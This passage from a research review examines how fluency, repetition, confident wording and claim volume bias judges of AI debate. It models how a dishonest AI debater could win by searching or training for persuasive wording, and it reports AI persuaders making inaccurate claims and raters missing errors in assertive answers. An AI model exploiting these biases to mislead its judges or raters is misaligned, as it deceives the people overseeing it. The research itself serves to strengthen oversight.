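A debater can also repeat a claim in every turn. In most experiments, people see a statement no more than three times before the test, but Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people statements up to 9 times in one experiment and 27 in another, and judged truth rose with the number of repetitions. The debater could also reword the claim each time. In the meta-analysis by Ye and colleagues, paraphrased statements had a larger estimated effect than exact copies (0.63 against 0.36),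 but the difference was not significant and the figure for paraphrases rests on only 16 effect sizes.

### Print and wording over time

There is much less evidence on how long the effects of the other cues last. In the experiments on color, rhyme, concrete wording and sentence structure, participants judged each statement while reading it or just after, so the experiments did not test whether the effects lasted until the next day. Photos are the main exception. In the study by Fenn and colleagues, their effect had hardly faded after 48 hours.

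The effects of repetition are a poor guide to how long the effects of presentation last. A repeated statement feels easy because the earlier reading left something in memory, so the ease can last as long as the memory. Dark blue print makes a statement easier to read only while the reader is looking at it. If someone judges a statement true because it is clearly printed, the belief could last only if they remember judging it true, or if reading the statement left links in memory that make it seem true later, which would also have happened with pale print. The effect of rhyme might last longer, because people remember rhymes and may repeat them to themselves, but the rhyme experiments didn't test this.

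This gap in the evidence doesn't matter much for debate. A cue only has to work for the few minutes in which the judge reads and decides, and experimenters measured the effects of print and wording under those conditions.

### Prior knowledge

Fazio, Brashier and colleagues (2015) found in *Knowledge does not protect against illusory truth* that repetition raised judged truth even when people knew better. Researchers had long assumed that repetition influences people only when they don't know the answer. *A Simple Method for Comparing Complex Models* describes the study's second experiment, in which 39 participants judged 176 statements. Half were probably familiar, such as "The Pacific Ocean is the largest ocean on Earth", and half were obscure, such as "Billy the Kid's last name is Garrett".

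Fazio and colleagues compared two models of how people might combine ease and knowledge. In the knowledge-first model, people search their memory and rely on ease only if they find nothing. In the ease-first model, they sometimes answer "true" because a statement feels easy, without consulting what they know.

Suppose that people know the answer 60% of the time, that ease leads them to call a repeated statement "true" 20% of the time when it comes into play, and that they guess "true" 40% of the time when they have nothing else to go on. For new statements, ease plays no part, so both models predict that people will accept 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 76% of true statements and 0.4 × 0.4 = 16% of false ones. After repetition, the knowledge-first model predicts 81% and 21%, so people accept more statements of both kinds but tell true from false as well as before. The ease-first model predicts 81% and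 33%, which shrinks the gap between true and false statements from 60 points to 48.

The ease-first model fitted the 2015 study's data, but the knowledge-first model did not. However, both models assume that people are equally good at recognizing true and false statements, which Schmidt and Heck question in *Multinomial models of the repetition-based truth effect*. People can easily tell that the Mediterranean is not the largest ocean on Earth, but more would be fooled by the same claim about the Atlantic. When they allowed knowledge of true and false statements to differ, the knowledge-first model also fitted the 2015 data well.

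Schmidt and Heck ran three experiments with 618 participants in total. In the first, people who had learned that 30% of the statements were true accepted 71% of familiar true statements when these were new to the experiment and 75% when they were repeated. For familiar false statements, the figures were 15% and 25%. This pattern fits the ease-first model, but the knowledge-first model can also produce it if people are worse at recognizing false statements than true ones. Only the third experiment clearly favored the ease-first model, so Schmidt and Heck support the 2015 conclusion only cautiously. *Rethinking Knowledge's Impact on the Illusory Truth Effect* (2025) also addresses the model from the 2015 study.

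Knowledge limits how much repetition can affect people's judgments of truth. *Modeling the link between the plausibility of statements and the truth effect* describes a 2019 model in which repetition adds the same amount to the plausibility of every statement. In this model, repetition changes people's answers most for statements that about half of them would accept without it. For example, an increase of 0.37 standard deviations in plausibility raises acceptance from 50% to 64%, but only from 95% to 98%.

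Debate is meant for questions on which the judge knows less than the debaters, so the judge starts with little knowledge to protect against fluency effects. The arguments supply some. If people consult their knowledge before relying on ease of processing, a judge who understands why a claim is false should not be swayed by its familiarity. If they rely on ease first, the judge might understand the refutation and still sometimes be influenced by how familiar the claim feels.

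### Judging accuracy at first sight

Ye and colleagues also grouped studies by what participants did and were told, and compared the groups. The table gives the effect of repetition in each group. The figures aren't adjusted for other differences between the groups.

| Condition | g [95% interval] | Effect sizes |
|---|---|---|
| Task at first reading: judge whether the statement is true | 0.10 [−0.03, 0.23] | 78 |
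| Task at first reading: something unrelated to truth | 0.42 [0.34, 0.50] | 213 |
| Task at first reading: just read or listen | 0.47 [0.34, 0.60] | 73 |
| Warning at first reading that some statements may be false | 0.34 [0.25, 0.43] | 163 |
| No warning at first reading | 0.44 [0.32, 0.57] | 41 |
| Warning before the final judgment | 0.38 [0.27, 0.48] | 66 |
| No warning before the final judgment | 0.37 [0.26, 0.49] | 41 |
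| Sign at first reading that the statement is false | −0.18 [−0.33, −0.03] | 40 |
| No sign at first reading | 0.43 [0.36, 0.50] | 287 |
| Sign at first reading that the statement is true | 0.70 [0.51, 0.88] | 33 |

When people judged whether statements were true on first reading them, repetition had little or no effect on their later judgments. The effect was still reduced after Ye and colleagues adjusted for other differences between studies. Bell and colleagues similarly found no repetition truth effect when people focused on accuracy.

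One explanation is that the question prompts people to recall what they know, so they rely less on how easily they process a statement. Another is that people try to give the same answer twice. To avoid this, Henderson, Simons and Barr had participants sort statements by topic instead. Ye and colleagues report that the protection remains after controlling for whether people remember the statements, which is evidence against a simple version of the second explanation. They also report that the protection wears off after about two days, which is longer than a debate usually lasts.

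A debate judge should have this protection, because evaluating claims is the judge's job, but the protection may be incomplete. Participants in these studies rated one sentence at a time, while a judge reading a paragraph of argument may assess only the disputed claims and take in the rest as background. If a debater later relies on one of those background claims, the judge will find it familiar without having examined it.

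Focusing on accuracy also protects only against repetition. In the experiments on print, rhyme and wording, people were already judging truth or accuracy when they first saw the claims, and some of the cues still had an effect. If listeners focus on accuracy, a debater may gain little by repeating a claim, but those experiments give no reason to expect that wording it well would stop helping.

### Warnings and corrections

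In Ye and colleagues' meta-analysis, warning people that some statements might be false made no clear difference, whether the warning came before the first reading or before the final judgment. This is weak evidence that warnings fail. Many papers don't report whether participants were warned, so Ye and colleagues treated this information as missing for 162 of the 366 effect sizes at the first reading and 259 at the final judgment. They also excluded studies of interventions designed to reduce the effect, which probably used the strongest warnings.

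Individual experiments give a little more reason to think warnings work. Jalbert and colleagues found that a warning reduced the effect when it came with the instructions for the first reading, but not when it came later. A warning probably works best then because it makes people question statements as they read them, as judging their truth does. Calio, Nadarevic and Musch (2020) also found that explicit warnings reduce the effect. Still, Henderson, Simons and Barr cite work in which the effect persisted even though people had been told to avoid it.

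Developers could easily give debate judges the protection of a warning before they read anything, but a warning about repetition may not reduce the effects of wording. The Croatian study of rhyming proverbs was inconclusive about whether a caution helped, and a warning made no meaningful difference to people's preference for "more" over "less".

Telling people which statements are false works much better. In studies that did this, repeated statements seemed less true than new ones, which is why the figure in the table is negative. Ye and colleagues compared different ways of indicating that a statement was false. The reversal was largest when people received feedback, either after reading all the statements (g = −1.12) or immediately after each one (g = −0.91). Learning that a particular source was unreliable also reversed the effect (g = −0.73), as did phrases such as "it is unlikely that"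 (g = −0.57). Labels that marked a statement as false or disputed had no reliable effect (g = 0.04), but this estimate is based on only five effect sizes, and the others on at most 16.

These figures partly reflect what people learned from the signs. Someone who remembers that a statement was marked false has a good reason to reject it, whatever effect repetition has on them. Similarly, remembering that a statement was marked true is a good reason to accept it, which explains part of the large effect for those statements.

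Debaters can give a judge similar help by pointing out each other's false claims, but their objections are less reliable than the signs in these experiments. The signs came from an experimenter who knew the answers and had no reason to mislead anyone, while a debater gains by discrediting true claims as well as false ones. Simply writing "that is false" gives the judge almost no information, since both sides can write it. The judge has to work out which objections are sound, and the quality of the writing could influence that judgment too.

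### Money, time and effort

Speckmann and Unkelbach studied whether paying people to be accurate weakens the effect, and Ye and colleagues report that it persists under such incentives. Schmidt and Heck's experiments also suggest that it persists. In the first, which paid nothing extra for correct answers, people accepted repeated statements more often than new ones by an average of 9 percentage points. The difference was 7 points in the second experiment, where accurate participants could increase their fee by up to 50%, and 8 points in the third, where they could increase it by up to 150%. The comparison is rough because people were not randomly assigned to the experiments with and without bonuses, and those who could earn a bonus also saw how accurate they were as they went along.

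More time to judge doesn't seem to weaken the effect either. It was about the same whether people had five seconds or less to judge each statement (g = 0.42) or as long as they liked (g = 0.37). It was smaller when experimenters fixed the time at more than five seconds (g = 0.27), but that figure rests on only 19 effect sizes and the difference was not significant. In *The Trajectory of Truth*, repetition affected people about equally however long they spent on the test. In *The Role of Motivation and Prior Knowledge in the Illusory Truth Effect*, a cue meant to motivate people didn't reduce the effect, even when they had relevant knowledge.

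Paying judges for accuracy and giving them plenty of time, as developers would probably want to do, might help more in debate than it did in these experiments. Someone deciding whether cactuses can procreate by parthenogenesis has no evidence to consider, so thinking harder can't replace a feeling of ease with something better. A debate judge has arguments to compare and sometimes quotations to check. Experiments on single statements can't show whether time and money do more good under those conditions.

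Paying judges for accuracy also requires someone who knows the right answer. Developers can do this with practice questions, but debate is meant to settle questions that nobody can check independently.

### Suspicion of the source

Repetition affects people less when they have reason to doubt what they are reading. Ye and colleagues found in their meta-analysis that the effect of repetition was 0.17 for news headlines and 0.41 for standard statements. They suggest that people may read social media posts more cautiously, but also note that researchers often didn't choose these headlines to be ambiguous. Repetition has less effect on judgments of headlines that are obviously true or false.

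Schmidt and Heck told some participants that most of the statements were true and others that most were false, and kept a colored reminder on the screen. In the two experiments that paid participants for accuracy, repetition raised the share of "true" answers by 10 or 11 points among people who expected mostly true statements, but by only 4 or 5 among those who expected mostly false ones. In the unpaid experiment, it raised the share by about 9 points in both groups. Payment may have given people a reason to use what they had been told, but the paid experiments also gave them feedback, which could explain the difference instead.

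General suspicion doesn't count against either debater more than the other, but it could still help if it made the judge rely less on how easy claims are to process, because the more fluent debater would then have less of an advantage. But developers can't honestly tell a judge that most of the claims in a debate are false. They can say that one of the two answers is probably wrong, but a debater can defend a wrong answer with mostly true claims.

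Distrust of a particular speaker seems to be more effective, since repeating the politicians' claims did not make them more believable to people who distrusted those politicians. A judge has no such distrust at the start of a debate but might develop it after a debater is caught in a lie. A smooth debater might also gain trust as the debate goes on. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports four preregistered experiments in which people found a source more credible when its statements were repeated.

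## Do presentation cues still work in whole arguments, including those written by AI?

Presentation cues should influence people's judgments of arguments less than their judgments of trivia, because an argument gives them reasons to compare and usually more time to compare them. But a page of argument also contains many more cues than a sentence does, including length, tone and vocabulary as well as typeface, and these can have opposing effects. Plainer wording can also help people follow the reasoning, so they may find the plain version more convincing because they understood it better.

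### Logic problems in hard-to-read print

The simplest arguments that psychologists use are syllogisms, which have two premises and a conclusion. People tend to accept a syllogism if they already believe its conclusion, a tendency called belief bias. For example, "All fish can swim; some pets can swim; so some pets are fish" sounds reasonable because some pets are fish. But the conclusion doesn't follow, which becomes obvious if we replace "fish" with "sharks".

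Trippas, Handley and Verde (2014), in *Fluency and belief bias in deductive reasoning*, tested whether hard-to-read print changes how people judge deductive arguments. They gave 76 students 64 syllogisms each. Half the students read them in bold black Courier and half in a smaller, pale gray, italic script. The students judged whether each argument was valid and rated their confidence. From these ratings, Trippas and colleagues separately estimated how well students could tell valid arguments from invalid ones and how readily they answered "valid" whatever the logic, because a simple count of correct answers can confuse the two.

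Students were better at telling valid arguments from invalid ones when they read them in clear Courier type than in a hard-to-read script. For a randomly chosen pair of one valid and one invalid argument, the chance that a student leaned more toward "valid" for the valid one was 74% with Courier and 64% with the script. The evidence for this difference is moderate, with a Bayes factor of 3.3 and 38 students in each group. Alter and colleagues had suggested that difficult print makes people think harder, which predicts the opposite result. The results also did not fit the idea that clear print makes arguments seem sounder, which predicts that students who read Courier would answer "valid" more readily.

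The print made no detectable difference to belief bias. Trippas and colleagues don't report testing whether it changed how readily students answered "valid" overall, but the averages barely differ, and the group that read the script did so slightly more readily, if anything.

They suggest that hard-to-read print uses up attention that people need for the logic. Given this result and the failures to replicate Alter and colleagues' finding, including one by Thompson and colleagues, developers have no good reason to make a debate transcript hard to read in the hope that the judge will be more careful.

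### Plain language in longer texts

In *Designing persuasive health materials using processing fluency*, Okuhara, Ishikawa and colleagues (2017) reviewed 40 publications and concluded that people judge material more favorably when it is easier to process, whatever makes it easier. But they listed each study's main result instead of estimating an average effect. They also searched for the phrase "processing fluency", which favors papers by researchers who already explain their results in terms of fluency.

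A few of the studies they list used longer texts. Rennekamp wrote a more readable and a less readable version of a real company's financial disclosure and asked participants to value the company's stock. The readable version led to more positive judgments when the news was good and more negative ones when it was bad, so plain wording didn't simply make people think well of the company. Participants may have understood the news better, or they may have believed it more, since they were also more likely to trust the readable report. Plain writing would mostly help debaters with good evidence if it improves understanding, but it would also help liars if it increases belief.

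Easy texts can also make readers overconfident. Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues found that easy popular-science texts made lay readers more confident in their own judgment and less inclined to consult an expert. Popular texts are easy partly because their writers leave out complications, so a reader can mistake understanding the simplified version for understanding the question. A debate judge who makes that mistake might decide before asking about an important complication.

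The journal *PNAS* publishes a lay summary alongside each paper's technical abstract. For *From complexity to clarity*, Markowitz (2024) had GPT-4 write a new lay summary from each of 800 abstracts. GPT-4's summaries were simpler than the scientists' own (d = 0.58) on a measure that combined common words, informal style and short sentences. Markowitz then asked 274 people to read three summaries each, in either GPT-4's or the scientists' version, and to rate the writers. People rated the writers of the simpler summaries as more credible and trustworthy, but less intelligent.

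This is weak evidence that ease makes claims seem truer. Markowitz asked participants about the authors, not about whether their findings were true. He chose the five pairs of summaries whose vocabulary differed most. He also told participants to "make your judgments based on how the summary is written", which encouraged them to let style affect their answers. In another experiment, people understood the research better after reading GPT-4's summaries, so the simple wording did more than create a feeling of ease.

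The lower intelligence ratings resemble pro-jargon bias, in which readers mistake technical language for expertise. However, Okuhara and colleagues cite earlier experiments by Oppenheimer in which readers judged writers less favorably when their essays were needlessly complex. Simple writing may therefore make a writer seem more or less capable, depending on the reader and the subject.

### Confident wording

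AI developers use people's ratings of AI answers to compare and train their systems, so it matters whether style affects the ratings. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, varied the style of answers by language models of the time by adding hidden instructions to the models' input, such as to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or to use "only short words and simple language". Crowdworkers then marked errors in the answers, and Hosking and colleagues carefully checked a subset themselves. The table gives the share of answers that each group marked as factually wrong, excluding refusals.

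| Instruction to the model | Crowdworkers | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Be cautious and uncertain | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Be authoritative and assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |
| Use short words and simple language | 5.1% | 25.0% |
| Use long words and technical terms | 4.4% | 18.6% |

Crowdworkers seem to have missed most of the errors, although they were instructed to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. They did worst with the assertive answers, marking about one error for every eleven the researchers found, compared with more than one for every two in the cautious answers. Confident wording therefore seems to have made mistakes harder to notice.

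The comparison doesn't fully isolate tone, because the answers written to sound cautious tended to be shorter, with fewer facts that could be wrong. The figures are also rough. The researchers checked 300 answers for factual errors, about 60 for each of the five instructions, and they acknowledge that they were not strictly unbiased judges.

Complexity, which is closer to ease of reading, had much less effect. The crowdworkers marked errors in simple and complex answers at about the same rate. The researchers found more errors in the simple ones (25.0% against 18.6%), so the crowdworkers may have been too lenient with them, but with about 60 answers in each group the difference could easily be due to chance. Other raters gave the complex answers slightly higher marks for overall quality, the opposite of what fluency theory predicts.

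The models in this study are now several generations old, so their error rates are a poor guide to current systems. Its findings about human readers have probably dated less. The study also provides early evidence that training on human preferences may make models more assertive. Llama 2, which Meta had trained on a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good. Hosking and colleagues call this evidence preliminary because the models differed in other ways too.

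In an experiment reported in *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025), people became more confident in their own answers after seeing an AI system's answer, particularly when it came with a statement of how confident the system was.

### Longer explanations

People also trust an answer more when it comes with a longer explanation. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed participants questions and an AI system's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. In one set of experiments, 179 people saw answers by GPT-3.5, PaLM2 or GPT-4o that varied independently in length and in how sure they sounded. The longest explanations typically had 64 to 115 words and the short ones 24 to 34. Some answers had no explanation, only a phrase such as "I am not sure that the answer is".

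People were most confident in answers with long explanations and least confident in answers with none, but long explanations didn't make them better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A randomly chosen right answer had a 54% chance of getting a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one when the explanations were long, and a 57% chance when there were none, compared with 50% for guessing. People were also much more confident in answers worded with certainty than in answers that weren't.

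Ease of reading can't explain the effect of length, because a hundred words take more work to read than nine. More likely, people assume that whoever can explain an answer at length understands it. This is often reasonable when the writer is a person, but an AI system can also write a long explanation of a wrong answer.

The participants had little chance of spotting such mistakes, because the questions were hard for people without specialist knowledge. In the multiple-choice experiments, people also had to choose an answer themselves, and 82% of the time they chose the AI system's answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the AI system was right 39% of the time.

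Steyvers and colleagues then estimated what would happen if an AI system sounded sure only when its internal probabilities favored its answer. They did this by selecting the ratings people had given when the tone matched those probabilities. In these cases, people were better at telling which of the system's answers were right, although their own answers became no more accurate. Hedging this way would help users, but a debater who wants to win has no reason to sound unsure.

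### Persuasive AI that isn't easy to read

Carrasco-Farré (2024) found that arguments written by AI persuaded people despite being harder to read than arguments written by people, so ease of reading may not be the main reason AI arguments persuade. *A Survey on Moral Foundation Theory and Pre-Trained Language Models* (2024) reports that the AI arguments also contained more moral language, and suggests that this helped them persuade people.

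In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), nearly 77,000 UK adults discussed a political issue with one of 19 AI models and rated their agreement with a policy position before and after. The researchers instructed the models to use one of eight strategies, such as telling stories, appealing to the listener's moral values, or giving facts and evidence. Giving facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 8.3 points when the models were told only to be as persuasive as possible. Moral appeals did worse than that basic instruction.

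Models were more persuasive when they used strategies that led them to make more factual claims, with each additional claim associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all experimental conditions. This doesn't prove that the claims caused the persuasion, since the strategies also differed in other ways.

The most persuasive AI models made many claims, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that arguments persuade by being easy to process. One version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation when told to use facts. Okuhara and colleagues, by contrast, advise health writers to limit the number of key points so that readers can process the material easily. They also describe an experiment by Rothman and Schwarz in which people with no family history of heart disease felt less vulnerable after recalling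 eight things that increased their risk than after recalling three, presumably because eight were hard to think of. GPT-4o's listeners didn't have to think of the claims themselves, which may be why a large number didn't put them off.

Greater persuasiveness came with lower accuracy. Hackenburg and colleagues checked the claims using an AI system with web access, whose ratings agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (r = 0.84). When the same version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other instructions. They estimate that an AI system designed for maximum persuasion would make about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of 5.6 claims and 16% across their experiments.

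They also tried a method similar to debate training. They trained a model to predict which reply would change a listener's mind the most, then used it to choose among at least 12 candidate replies at each turn. With open-source models, this increased persuasion by 2.3 points and reduced the share of accurate claims by 2.2 points.

False claims don't seem to be more persuasive in themselves. When the researchers told a model to make up information, it made more false claims but did not become more persuasive. Inaccuracy may be a side effect of making many claims. If so, a judge who rewards the better-supported case could train debaters to make more false claims, even if the judge never prefers a false claim to a true one.

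### Outmatching expert debaters

In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, a June preprint, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared newer AI models with skilled human persuaders. They ran four preregistered experiments with 6,923 listeners, who weren't told whether they were chatting with a person or an AI model. The human persuaders included 56 competitive debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the policy issues, spent about eight paid hours researching them, and competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

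The AI models still shifted opinions by about 5 points more than the debaters did. For a second experiment, 43 of the debaters came back for eight hours of coaching. They practiced against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. The researchers also tested AI models limited to roughly the length and speed of the debaters' messages. The last column of the table shows how far each fell short of the unlimited AI, in points on the 100-point agreement scale.

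| Persuader | Words per message | Seconds to reply | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debaters | 54 | 95 | 6.0 |
| Debaters after coaching | 59 | 110 | 4.1 |
| AI with limits | 55 | 92 | 4.2 |
| AI without limits | 294 | Under 1 | – |

When researchers limited the AI's message length and speed, it was no more persuasive than the coached debaters (difference 0.0 points, 95% CI −1.7 to 1.6). Its messages were less than a fifth as long as before and presumably easier to take in, yet its effect fell by about 30%. The researchers imposed both limits at once, so the experiment can't show which mattered more.

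They attribute most of the AI's advantage to the number of factual claims it made, which fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12 under the limits. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. But the number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters were as persuasive as the limited AI with fewer than half as many claims. Coaching had increased their claims by 54%, to between four and five per conversation.

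Whether the number of claims counts as a presentation cue depends on why the claims persuade people. Each claim may add some support, which would be an effect of content. A long list may also be more likely to include the argument a particular listener cares about. Or listeners may take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims, which would make quantity a cue like rhyme or clear print. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data don't distinguish between these explanations.

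Confident wording doesn't explain the AI's success here. The AI hedged less than the human persuaders but also used fewer emphatic words, and its advantage remained after the researchers adjusted for both. They note that *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* by Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had found that maximizers, a type of emphatic word such as "completely", helped explain an AI model's advantage over people paid to persuade.

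Listeners were very bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether the listener felt the persuader had "lied or made things up" (r = 0.05). Listeners' feeling of having learned a lot was as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones.

AI isn't more persuasive than people in every format. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and humans. Studies may disagree partly because their formats differ. In 2025 experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a conversation with an AI model was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message by the same model, and a single message gives an AI system little chance to use its speed.

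The persuasion experiments also measured opinions about policy, and someone who comes to favor a policy hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Nobody argued the other side, so a false claim went unanswered unless the listener questioned it. In a debate, an opponent would have a strong reason to answer it, and both sides could write equally fast. A length limit would reduce the number of claims to answer but might not make them easier to check. The AI made roughly one factual claim for every 30 words when its length was limited, compared with about one for every 50 when it wasn't.

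## How far could a small presentation bias change who wins a debate?

Most presentation cues that psychologists have tested have small effects on whether people believe a single statement. Whether a small effect could decide a debate depends on how strong the evidence is, how well the other side writes, how many wordings a debater can try, and how many judges vote. A simple model shows how these factors combine. Its numbers are all illustrative, because nobody has measured the quantities in it for a real debate.

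### One judge, one verdict

Suppose that a debate leaves the judge with an overall sense of which side is ahead. Part of that sense comes from the evidence. Let m be the honest side's lead in evidence and b the other side's lead in presentation, meaning how far its better wording pulls the judge toward it. The rest is noise, such as a misread line or an objection that the judge happened to forget. If the noise follows a bell curve, and we measure m and b in units of its standard deviation, then

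P(honest side wins) = Φ(m − b),

where Φ again gives the share of a standard bell curve below a given point.

Only evidence that the judge takes in counts toward m. Liu and colleagues point out that exposing a flaw is useful only if the judge recognizes it as one. A debater with a decisive objection that the judge can't follow therefore has a small m.

Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when neither side has an advantage in presentation. Then m is 0.84, because Φ(0.84) is 0.80. If the dishonest side gains a presentation lead of b = 0.1, accuracy falls to Φ(0.74), or about 77%. With b = 0.37 it falls to about 68%, so the judge makes about 32 mistakes per 100 debates instead of 20.

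The damage also depends on how close the debate is. If the evidence is strong enough for the judge to be right 95% of the time without the bias, a bias of 0.37 lowers accuracy to 90%. If the judge would be right only 62% of the time (m = 0.3), the same bias lowers accuracy to 47%, so the dishonest side wins more than half the time. However strong the evidence is, a bias of 0.1 lowers a single judge's accuracy by at most 4 percentage points, and a bias of 0.37 lowers it by at most 15.

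### Why a published effect size is not b

The value 0.1 is about the size of the weakest effects in the wording experiments, and 0.37 matches the estimate for the repetition truth effect. But neither is a measurement of b, and putting a published d, g or dz into the formula would be a mistake.

The effect sizes d, g and dz are in different units from b because they depend on the spread of scores in an experiment. The unit of b is the judge's noise, which is how much similar judges would vary in their sense of who is ahead if they read the same debate many times.

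Under some assumptions, we can convert d into b. Suppose the judge forms an independent impression of each side, and each impression is as noisy as the ratings used to calculate d. The difference between the two impressions has √2 times the standard deviation of one, so d = 0.37 would become b = 0.26, and accuracy would fall from 80% to 72% instead of 68%. But ratings in an experiment also vary because some people rate everything highly. That tendency would affect both sides of a debate equally, so the real noise could be smaller than we assumed, which would make b larger.

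The difference between trivia and whole arguments matters more, and it could make b smaller or larger than an effect measured on single statements.

An experimenter could estimate b directly by rewriting one side's arguments in better prose, keeping the evidence the same, and comparing the verdicts. If the honest side won 80% of debates against the plain version and 77% against the polished one, b would be about 0.1. An 80% chance of detecting that difference would require about 3,000 independent verdicts on each version, compared with about 210 for a bias of 0.37. An experiment with a few hundred verdicts could therefore rule out a large presentation bias but easily miss a small one.

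### When both sides write well

In this model, only the difference in presentation between the two sides matters. If each side's prose shifts the judge toward that side by 0.25, b is zero and accuracy is 80%, the same as if both wrote equally badly. An honest debater can therefore offset an opponent's polish by writing equally well, without having to persuade the judge to ignore style. Debate has this advantage over methods in which a person rates a single AI system's answer, because nobody writes an equally fluent reply in those methods.

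Equal polish could still lower the judge's accuracy if it made the evidence harder to assess. Suppose both sides write so smoothly that the judge skims and misses some objections, which lowers m from 0.84 to 0.6. Accuracy then falls to 73%, even though b is still zero.

### Searching for the best wording

A human debater might draft an argument two or three times, while an AI system can write hundreds of versions and submit the one it expects to work best. Suppose that versions of an argument with the same evidence differ in their pull on the judge, with a standard deviation of 0.1. A typical version has no advantage, and only about one in six has a pull of 0.1 or more.

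The best of 100 draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. A debater who could tell exactly which of 100 versions was best would gain about 0.25, and the judge's accuracy would fall from 80% to 72%. No debater could predict a judge that well. If the debater's predictions had a correlation of 0.5 with each version's actual pull on the judge, the expected gain would be half as large, and accuracy would fall only to 76%.

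| Versions tried | Gain with perfect prediction | Judge's accuracy | Gain if prediction correlates at 0.5 | Judge's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 80% | 0 | 80% |
| 10 | 0.15 | 75% | 0.08 | 78% |
| 100 | 0.25 | 72% | 0.13 | 76% |
| 10,000 | 0.39 | 68% | 0.19 | 74% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.49 | 64% | 0.24 | 73% |

The gains from trying more versions shrink quickly, and the last rows assume that extremely persuasive versions are as common as a bell curve predicts, which nobody knows. Most debaters would gain more from predicting the judge better than from trying more versions. With a correlation of 0.5, a debater who tried a million versions would gain slightly less than one who tried 100 and could predict the judge perfectly.

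A correlation of 0.5 is plausible. In King-Nyberg's experiments, the intraclass correlation for a photo's effect on a given claim was 0.28. If that figure describes single experiments, the result of one experiment correlates with a photo's true effect at about the square root of 0.28, or 0.53. A debater who tested many photos on one group of people and chose the most effective could therefore expect about half the gain of someone who knew every photo's true effect. Selection has also worked on whole messages. Hackenburg's team made models more persuasive by choosing among a dozen or more candidate replies.

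Training can have the same effect as search, but it can go beyond the best wording in one batch because each round starts from the wordings that won the previous round. The model puts no limit on this effect, though there must be some limit on how much a judge responds to prose.

If both debaters search equally hard, their gains cancel on average. With 100 versions each, the gains in any one debate typically differ by about 0.06, which hardly changes the judge's accuracy. Search becomes a problem when the honest side has fewer good versions to choose from, for example because it has to keep its qualifications. Suppose the honest side's versions therefore vary half as much, with a standard deviation of 0.05. If both sides choose perfectly from 100 versions, the honest side gains 0.125, the dishonest side gains 0.25, and accuracy falls to 76%. Accuracy would fall by the same amount if only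 the dishonest side searched, with a correlation of 0.5.

### Adding more judges

The usual remedy for an unreliable judge is to take a majority vote of several judges, which works very well against noise. In a close debate with m = 0.3, a single judge is right 62% of the time. If 101 judges read the debate independently and neither side has an advantage in presentation, the majority is right about 99% of the time.

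But if all the judges share a preference for the dishonest side's prose, their votes share it too. This table shows how often the majority is right when m = 0.3:

| Presentation bias b | 1 judge | 11 judges | 101 judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 62% | 79% | 99% |
| 0.1 | 58% | 71% | 95% |
| 0.2 | 54% | 61% | 79% |
| 0.3 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.37 | 47% | 42% | 29% |

With b = 0.37, each judge is right 47% of the time, slightly worse than a coin flip. A large panel of such judges reaches the wrong verdict fairly reliably, and adding more judges makes a wrong verdict more likely.

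The panel fails only because the bias is larger than the lead in evidence. If m were 0.84, a panel of 101 judges would be right more than 99.9% of the time even with b = 0.37. So a large panel can tolerate a presentation bias when the evidence is clear, but it does worse than a single judge when the lead in evidence is smaller than the bias.

Real questions would include both kinds. Suppose the lead in evidence varies from question to question along a bell curve with a mean of 1.19 and a standard deviation of 1. A single unbiased judge would then be right 80% of the time. On about 12% of these questions, the evidence that reaches the judge favors the wrong answer, so even a huge panel can't do better than 88%. With a bias of 0.37, the panel is right 79% of the time, compared with 72% for a single judge with the same bias. The bias causes nearly half of the panel's mistakes.

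Suppose a more careful judge, with more time and better tools, has half the noise but the same bias toward good prose. In units of the new noise, m rises from 0.84 to 1.68 and b from 0.37 to 0.74. Accuracy rises from 68% to 83%, but without the bias it would have been 95%.

These calculations assume that every judge has the same preference. If some judges prefer plain prose and others are impressed by technical vocabulary, their preferences partly cancel out, and the verdict of a large panel depends on their average preference. Developers might therefore gain more from recruiting judges with different tastes than from recruiting more judges of the same kind.

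A similar limit applies to evidence. An unreviewed blog post, *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*, points out that if the errors in any two pieces of evidence have a correlation of 0.01, no amount of it is worth more than 100 independent pieces. Checking the pieces one at a time wouldn't reveal the correlation, because each would have the normal error rate.

### The judge as an oracle that is sometimes wrong

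Theorists who study debate usually leave out style. They represent the judge as an oracle, which in computer science means a black box that answers any question in a single step. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), for example, treats human judgment as a function that assigns a yes or no to each question. In principle, one could find the answer by asking the oracle about every argument and counterargument, but this would take far too long, so theorists design rules under which two competing debaters reveal the answer that process would have given.

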